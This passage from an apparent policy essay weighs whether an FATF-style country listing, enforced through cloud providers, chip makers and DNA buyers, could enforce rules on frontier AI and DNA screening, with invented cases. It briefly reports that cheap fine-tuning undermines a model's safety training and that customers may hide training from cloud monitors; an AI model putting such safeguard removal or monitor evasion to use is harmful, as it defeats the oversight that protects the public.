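The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has published something like a paper evaluation. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to score 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most countries had better institutions than technical means of testing models or verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report says its results should not be treated as a ranking of countries. That caution is understandable in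 a study with Chinese and Western contributors, but a body that lists countries could not take the same approach.

### Controls on biological design tools

An assessor would have hardly any rules to check. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American policy on DNA screening puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the people who build design tools. Another American policy, from July 2026, restricts dangerous experiments on pathogens but generally doesn't restrict purely computational research unless it involves a country or other entity of concern. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to models with "significant generality", which a tool that only designs proteins probably lacks.

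The United States once had a written threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the figure for other models. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. An assessor could have checked whether developers reported, but the threshold measured a model's size, which is weak evidence of whether it is dangerous.

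Design tools are also hard to supervise because university groups build many of them and put them online for anyone to download. A government can license a company that sells access to a model, but it can't recall a file that thousands of laboratories have downloaded. An assessor could perhaps ask whether public funders review a tool's risks before its release. Until governments agree on which tools are dangerous, it would be more practical to check the DNA that people order using these tools. This works only if screening programs can recognise AI-made designs, which NIST doubts.

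### Customer checks by computing providers

The idea of copying banks' customer checks comes from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Training a leading AI model takes so much computing power that most developers rent it from cloud companies. They propose that the American government make those companies verify any customer who rents more than a set amount, keep records, and report customers that match a high-risk profile.

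The threshold would be fairly easy to apply, because cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip does 10^15 operations a second, the total is about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold. The cloud company can work this out from its bills without looking at the customer's data.

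Biden's 2023 order also called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Ansari treats this as a precedent, though it lapsed with the rest of the order. He rates customer checks as achievable in the near term because the billing records already exist. But the regulators he reviews in the United States, Britain and the EU all rely on computing figures that companies report themselves, and they have no independent way to verify them.

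An assessor could therefore visit a cloud company much as the FATF's teams visit a bank, pick 20 large customers, and ask to see who owns each one and what it said it was doing. The weak points would also be similar. A customer refused in one country can try another, and a developer with its own data centre needs no cloud company, although Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme might cover such developers later. Banks have had these duties for decades, and the emails from invented shell companies showed that they carry them out unevenly.

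Customer checks would do little about biological design tools, because a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers would miss many models trained on biological data. But a government could use the checks to find out which developers of general-purpose models it should test.

### Proposals to copy the FATF

Several researchers have suggested the FATF as a model for AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, most of them then at AI companies or universities, propose an international organisation that would set safety standards, help governments carry them out and perhaps monitor compliance. They place the FATF between self-reporting, which is easy to agree on but easy to fake, and inspections of data centres, which would be far more intrusive.

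Ho and colleagues say many non-members adopt the FATF's standards because they think the standards serve their own interests. Fear of listing is also a large part of the reason, so an AI organisation might need more than a good argument. Ho and colleagues suggest incentives, including access to AI technology or computing for countries that take part and limits on AI imports from countries that don't. They also say a club of a few like-minded countries can decide quickly but may find it harder to bring in others later.

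*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, and another group of colleagues, sets out a more detailed plan. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each government to regulate its own companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

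Under certification, a country that did nothing would be shut out until it passed an evaluation, whereas now such a country stays off the FATF's lists unless a bad evaluation or a nomination brings it under review. Certification puts more pressure on governments, but the organisation would have to evaluate nearly every country before the scheme could fairly begin. The FATF expects one round of evaluations to take six years.

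In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar applies the FATF model to the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed on principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. He thinks government AI safety institutes could work together as financial intelligence units do, and that regional bodies could adapt the standard to local risks. But he doubts that the grey and black lists would transfer easily, because governments would have to cut off listed countries' access to AI systems or cloud computing, and the G7 would first need to agree much more closely on AI policy. He also notes that China wasn't part of the process.

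These proposals all concern AI, so the case for listing countries over biology is an inference from the FATF's record and from what assessors could check. The nearest published argument is in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), which suggests that American rules on who may sell to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. The United States is in effect already building a list, but of approved companies rather than rated countries.

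A list of companies is the fairer instrument, because a careful supplier doesn't suffer for a careless one in the same country. It works less well for finding suppliers that never apply, and only their own governments can inspect those. A first standard for governments could therefore be short:

1. Keep a register of every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines.
2. Require them all to screen orders and customers, whoever is paying.
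3. Give a regulator the power and staff to test them and to fine or close those that fail.
4. Require them to report suspicious orders and keep records that foreign investigators can request.

A visiting team could check all four, and the United States would fail the second.

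## Whether listing could enforce rules on AI and biology

Assessors could check whether a country makes its DNA companies screen orders, but a government that fails the check will probably change its law only if failing has consequences. The FATF's lists get their force, real or imagined, from foreign banks. Governments that want to enforce rules on AI and biology by listing could add those rules to the FATF's own standard, or set up a new body with its own list and find companies to fill the role that banks fill for the FATF.

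### Using the FATF's own rules

The FATF's main rules on proliferation financing are in Recommendations 1, 2 and 7. Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze, without delay, the money and property of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has named in sanctions against weapons programmes. In October 2020 the FATF extended Recommendation 1, which covers risk in general, to require governments and private firms to also work out how someone might break or evade those sanctions, and act to prevent it (FATF, 2020). At the same time it amended Recommendation 2 to require government agencies to coordinate this work.

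These rules depend on the Security Council. FATF guidance distinguishes two UN approaches. Resolution 1540 is meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors anywhere in the world. Other resolutions deal with North Korea and Iran and name people and companies linked to their programmes. Recommendation 7 enforces the asset freezes on those people and companies. Resolution 1540 has no list of names, so a bank can't use it to identify which accounts to freeze.

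Iran's case shows how closely the rule follows the Council. During the 2022–24 presidency of T. Raja Kumar, the FATF took Iran out of Recommendation 7 after a protest from Iran's finance minister, according to Iran Daily's *FATF delists Iran from Recommendation 7*. On 27 September 2025 the old UN sanctions came back into force. A month later, FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* confirmed that Recommendation 7 covers six resolutions on Iran, adopted between 2006 and 2010. (Iran's place on the black list is a separate matter and didn't change.)

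If the Council imposed similar sanctions over another country's biological weapons, Recommendation 7 would cover them too, because it applies to all current resolutions of this kind. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council won't sanction any of the five.

Sanctions of this kind would also miss the people DNA screening is meant to stop. Suppose a biologist in a country under no sanctions spends $400 of his salary on part of a dangerous virus from a company that doesn't screen orders. His bank sees a small payment to a laboratory supplier. Recommendation 7 doesn't apply because he isn't on a UN list, and the payment is unlikely to attract attention for any other reason.

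The method fits AI even worse. A developer that skips its safety tests pays for staff and electricity with its investors' money, just as a careful developer does, so a bank can't tell them apart by their payments.

The FATF could widen its standard, as it did when it added cryptocurrency businesses in October 2018, nearly ten years after Bitcoin appeared, according to the amendment history published with its current Recommendations (FATF 2012). But those businesses move money, which FATF assessors understand. A team of bank supervisors and prosecutors couldn't judge whether a screening program should have flagged a toxin gene. A bad rating on one new Recommendation would also rarely get a country listed. A country in the current round could fail it, have 13 other weak ratings and still stay below the threshold of 15 weak ratings.

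The record on proliferation financing isn't encouraging either. In June 2025 the FATF found that only 16 per cent of assessed countries were highly or substantially effective against it (FATF 2025). WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls, reports that in the same study the FATF asked for a definition of proliferation financing in its own glossary, 13 years after it took on the subject. The FATF also warned that the world knew less about North Korea's methods since a Russian veto ended the UN panel that monitored them. The existing rules could help catch a North Korean front company buying laboratory equipment, but they would do little about a careless DNA supplier.

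### Who would play the part of the correspondent bank

A new body for AI or biology would need companies that can hurt a listed country by withdrawing from it. Correspondent banks suit this role because a country needs them every day, the most important ones are in a few FATF member countries, and their supervisors can fine them. A small country's account also earns them so little that they may close it if their costs rise modestly.

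| Company | What it could withhold | Why it would act on a list | Could a listed country go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | New AI chips | Export law | With difficulty, through smugglers or with weaker chips |
| Cloud providers | Rented computing power | Law, or fear of blame | Yes, to another power's providers or its own data centres |
| AI companies | Access to their models | Law or reputation | Easily, by downloading open-weight models |
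| DNA makers | Synthetic DNA and benchtop machines | Law, or the conditions of research grants | Yes, especially if it has its own DNA company |
| Insurers | Cover for accidents and lawsuits | They already price risk by country | Yes, if its companies can go uninsured |
| Banks | Foreign payments | Supervisors | With difficulty |

**Chip makers.** Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so a listed country would struggle to find another supplier. But a chip keeps working for years after its sale, whereas a bank can close an account at any time. Ansari points out that American export controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale or to detect shipments through third countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department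 broke it up.

Engineers have proposed chips that would need a licence to keep running, so a supplier could cut off service much as a bank does. According to an estimate Ansari cites, leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to deploy them widely enough. He warns that chip-making may have spread to more countries by then, which would make the controls harder to impose.

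Chip makers also have a weaker motive than banks to cut off listed countries. A New York bank that drops a bank in Kathmandu loses one small account, but a chip maker that drops a country with big AI plans could lose billions of dollars, so it would probably do only what the law required.

Cloud providers come closest to correspondent banks, because they sell a service they can stop. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares them with banks and airlines, which already check customers and turn some away on governments' behalf. The paper suggests that cloud providers could keep records of large customers, check who they are, and refuse to run an unlicensed model.

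A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer uses, and can often tell whether the customer is training a model. Ansari reports that software has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has properly tested it on customers who try to hide what they are doing. But Heim and colleagues say that without access to the customer's code and data, the provider can't tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A list of countries would therefore help a cloud provider as it helps a bank, by replacing a judgement that the company can't easily make.

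Cloud computing is also concentrated in a few places. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. Of the 101 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) with such chips, 49 were in the United States or China. If American providers cut off a developer in a listed country, the developer could still try a Chinese provider, or split its work among several so that none sees all of it. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme would fail unless many governments adopted it. They also note that the biggest cloud providers either develop leading models or partner with companies that do, so some would have to police themselves.

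American AI companies could block users in a listed country, as several already do in China. This would inconvenience students and office workers, but a developer that skips its safety tests doesn't need a rival's chatbot. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who lose access to move to unsupervised suppliers. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools.

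**DNA makers.** If careful DNA companies stopped selling to a listed country, its scientists would have to buy from the careless company that got the country listed. Foreign buyers could apply more pressure by refusing to order from that company, as the new American policy tells federally funded laboratories to do with uncertified suppliers. Companies that sell chemicals and machines to DNA makers could also stop supplying the careless company.

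Insurers could easily factor a list into their prices, but a DNA company can operate without insurance unless the law requires it. Banks could add an AI or biology list to the country scores they already use, without needing to understand biology. But a wholesaler importing medicine would then be penalized for the failings of a laboratory he has never heard of. Banks would also have little reason to act unless their supervisors started asking about DNA.

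A list on AI would therefore work best through cloud providers, with chip makers in support, and a list on biology through the buyers of DNA. Both lists would need laws in the companies' home countries. Banks take the FATF's lists seriously partly because the law makes them responsible for spotting dirty money. Cloud providers have no such duty in the United States, where the Trump administration revoked the order that would have made them identify foreign customers.

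### Making governments enforce the list

Each government would prefer that others bear the cost of cutting off a listed country. To address this, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying a country only if its law restricts trade with uncertified countries.

Suppose France has a certificate and wants to keep buying AI products from an uncertified country. Under an ordinary agreement, it could simply do nothing. This plan makes enforcement the default, so France would have to repeal its own law and risk losing its certificate.

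Trager and colleagues admit that a stronger agreement would be harder to start. If a country with a large market later left, the others might also stop enforcing the rules. The FATF's Recommendation 19 already does something similar for the black list, but not for the grey list.

### What listing could do well

A club can act without a treaty. The FATF wrote its first Recommendations within a year and published its first blacklist four months after announcing the procedure. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the certification plan, suggests that a few major countries could start the scheme and let others join. Trager and colleagues think governments could agree on its structure within six months of a summit, though settling the safety standards would take longer.

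Listing can also get a neglected subject onto a government's agenda. Few finance ministers are likely to worry about DNA screening until their country is threatened with listing. Screening is also cheap compared with most FATF requirements, since a government needs only one law and a small regulator.

Some governments couldn't supervise AI companies even if they wanted to. Trager and colleagues propose that the international body could monitor companies for states that ask for help. This would help more than the threat of listing where the problem is a lack of trained people, as it is in many countries that the FATF rates badly.

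The standard would have to be modest at first. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU had binding general AI laws in all four areas they examined. Japan and Kenya covered all four, but only with non-binding rules. A body that demanded binding law everywhere would have to list most of the world, so listing wouldn't single anyone out. Screening the DNA of pathogens that governments already regulate would be an easier place to start.

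### The pace of AI

The FATF published its first list 11 years after its founding, and it expects its current round of evaluations to take six years. Ho and colleagues reported in 2023 that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. The table shows how the cost of matching a model that took $100 million to train would fall if that trend continued.

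| Years later | Cost of training an equally good model |
|---|---|
| 2 | $10 million |
| 6 (one FATF round) | $100,000 |
| 11 (the FATF's founding to its first list) | About $300 |

The last figure extrapolates the trend a long way, and the best models will also have improved by then. But even if costs fell half as fast, on a logarithmic scale, the model would cost about $3 million after six years. A country with no developers when the assessors visited could have dozens by the next visit.

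Cheaper training would strengthen the case for listing because more developers would be in small countries, which are easier to pressure. But it would also weaken the case, because a developer that can train a dangerous model for $100,000 doesn't need much from a cloud provider, so cutting off its cloud access would have less effect.

A new body wouldn't have to copy the FATF's timetable. FATF members took 11 years partly because they considered blacklists in the early 1990s and decided against them. The FATF can also move faster when a member nominates a country. Pakistan went from nomination to the grey list in about five months. A new body could rely more on nominations and short-notice tests, but it would then depend more on members' judgement, the part of the FATF's process most open to politics.

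### The United States and China

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent, according to figures Gomes takes from the research group Epoch AI. Most of the leading developers are in these two countries. If they stayed out of a new club, its list would deter neither of them. If they joined and the club worked by consensus, as the FATF does, either could block its own listing.

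Membership would still have some value, because members would have to accept evaluations, and evaluators can criticize even a country that nobody will list, as the FATF's did in their 2026 report on the United States. Visits to AI developers would be harder because the companies have secrets to protect. Trager and colleagues warn that states might use inspections to obtain leading companies' technology, which few governments worry about when assessors visit a bank.

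China would probably object to a club that began in the G7. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report by a mainly Chinese group with some foreign contributors, calls for a system centred on the UN. It draws lessons from the UN's nuclear, climate and health bodies and from the World Trade Organization, and argues that export controls haven't effectively stopped the spread of AI. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

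In September 2026 both countries took smaller steps. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", with another exchange due by November. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and the chip maker Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

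The accord includes some of the companies that could play the role for AI that correspondent banks play in finance, but it covers how they run themselves and doesn't commit them to refuse business with anyone else. Its auditors might produce evidence that assessors could use later. The talks with China could matter more for the most capable models. Ho and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to monitor compliance across major geopolitical divides, but that great powers might share an interest in safety.

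### Copies and single lapses

Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A country could come off a list after passing a good law, but the models its companies had already published would still be on computers all over the world. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine a model's safety training. The experiment also covered closed models whose owners let customers adapt them, so a rule that only stopped companies from publishing their models would leave part of the problem unsolved.

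Gomes concludes that restrictions without a supervised alternative may push people towards uses nobody can see. Similarly, when banks stop serving a country, its migrants turn to informal money dealers. But older open models fall behind newer ones, so a list that made a developer test its next model before publishing it would still have some value.

In biology, the bigger worry is that a public list might lead an attacker to a careless supplier. Suppose 20 companies sell DNA, and 18 screen orders and report suspicious ones. An attacker who doesn't know which two are careless has a 10 per cent chance of picking one of them at the first try, and a 90 per cent chance of being refused and reported to the authorities. If a list names the country where both careless companies are based, the attacker can go straight to them.

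A private warning would avoid this, but a list works through the fear of being named in public. A list of certified suppliers has a milder form of the same problem, because anyone can compare it with a trade directory to see which suppliers are missing.

### A small state with a careless DNA company

Saint Orsa is an invented island state with one DNA company. The company has 40 staff, fills 50,000 orders a year and sells $6 million worth of DNA, 70 per cent of it abroad. Twenty-five governments have formed a club and agreed that their laboratories will buy DNA only from countries that screen orders.

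In March the club's testers send the company 30 disguised orders for parts of regulated pathogens, and it fills 11 of them. The club warns the government privately and gives it six months.

- **If the club lists Saint Orsa:** the company could lose most of its foreign sales, worth $4.2 million a year.
- **If Saint Orsa screens:** a free program flags 1 per cent of orders, or 500 a year. At two hours each and $40 an hour, the follow-up costs $40,000. Two regulators cost another $100,000.

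The company asks parliament for the law, much as the Philippines' bankers did. In September the testers send 30 new orders, the company stops them all, and the club never publishes the country's name. Saint Orsa is easy to persuade because the company needs foreign customers, the government can do the work and nobody powerful objects.

If the company had sold mainly to people who liked that it asked no questions, it would have lost little business when the club's laboratories stopped buying from it. The club could then have asked the makers of the company's chemicals and machines to stop supplying it. The company could also have moved its machines to another island, and the club would have had to start again. An attacker could still have ordered from the company during those six months.

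### A major power with a careless AI developer

Zandria is an invented country that produces a fifth of the world's economic output and makes its own chips. One of its companies publishes an open-weight model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

If Zandria belongs to the club, another member can nominate it for listing, but Zandria's objection prevents consensus. Suppose instead that Zandria is an outsider and the club lists it.

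1. Foreign cloud providers cut off the developer, which has its own data centre.
2. Foreign chip makers stop selling to Zandria. The developer uses slower local chips, and its next model comes out a year late.
3. Banks add checks to Zandria's $2 trillion a year of trade with the club. If these cost 0.1 per cent, the bill is $2 billion, and importers in the club pay much of it. They complain to their own governments.
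4. Zandria retaliates by restricting exports of the minerals that the club's chip factories need.

People had downloaded the model 200,000 times in its first week, long before any of this happened. The listing delays the next model, which could be useful, but it also does serious harm to both sides.

The club would do better to pressure the developer directly. Suppose the company earns $3 billion a year from customers in club countries, who pay it to run its models for them. The club's governments could bar it from selling there until independent testers had examined its models, as the EU can already restrict models that break its rules. The company would then have a good reason to test its next model, and the rest of Zandria's economy wouldn't suffer. This wouldn't work on a developer that gives its models away and sells nothing abroad.
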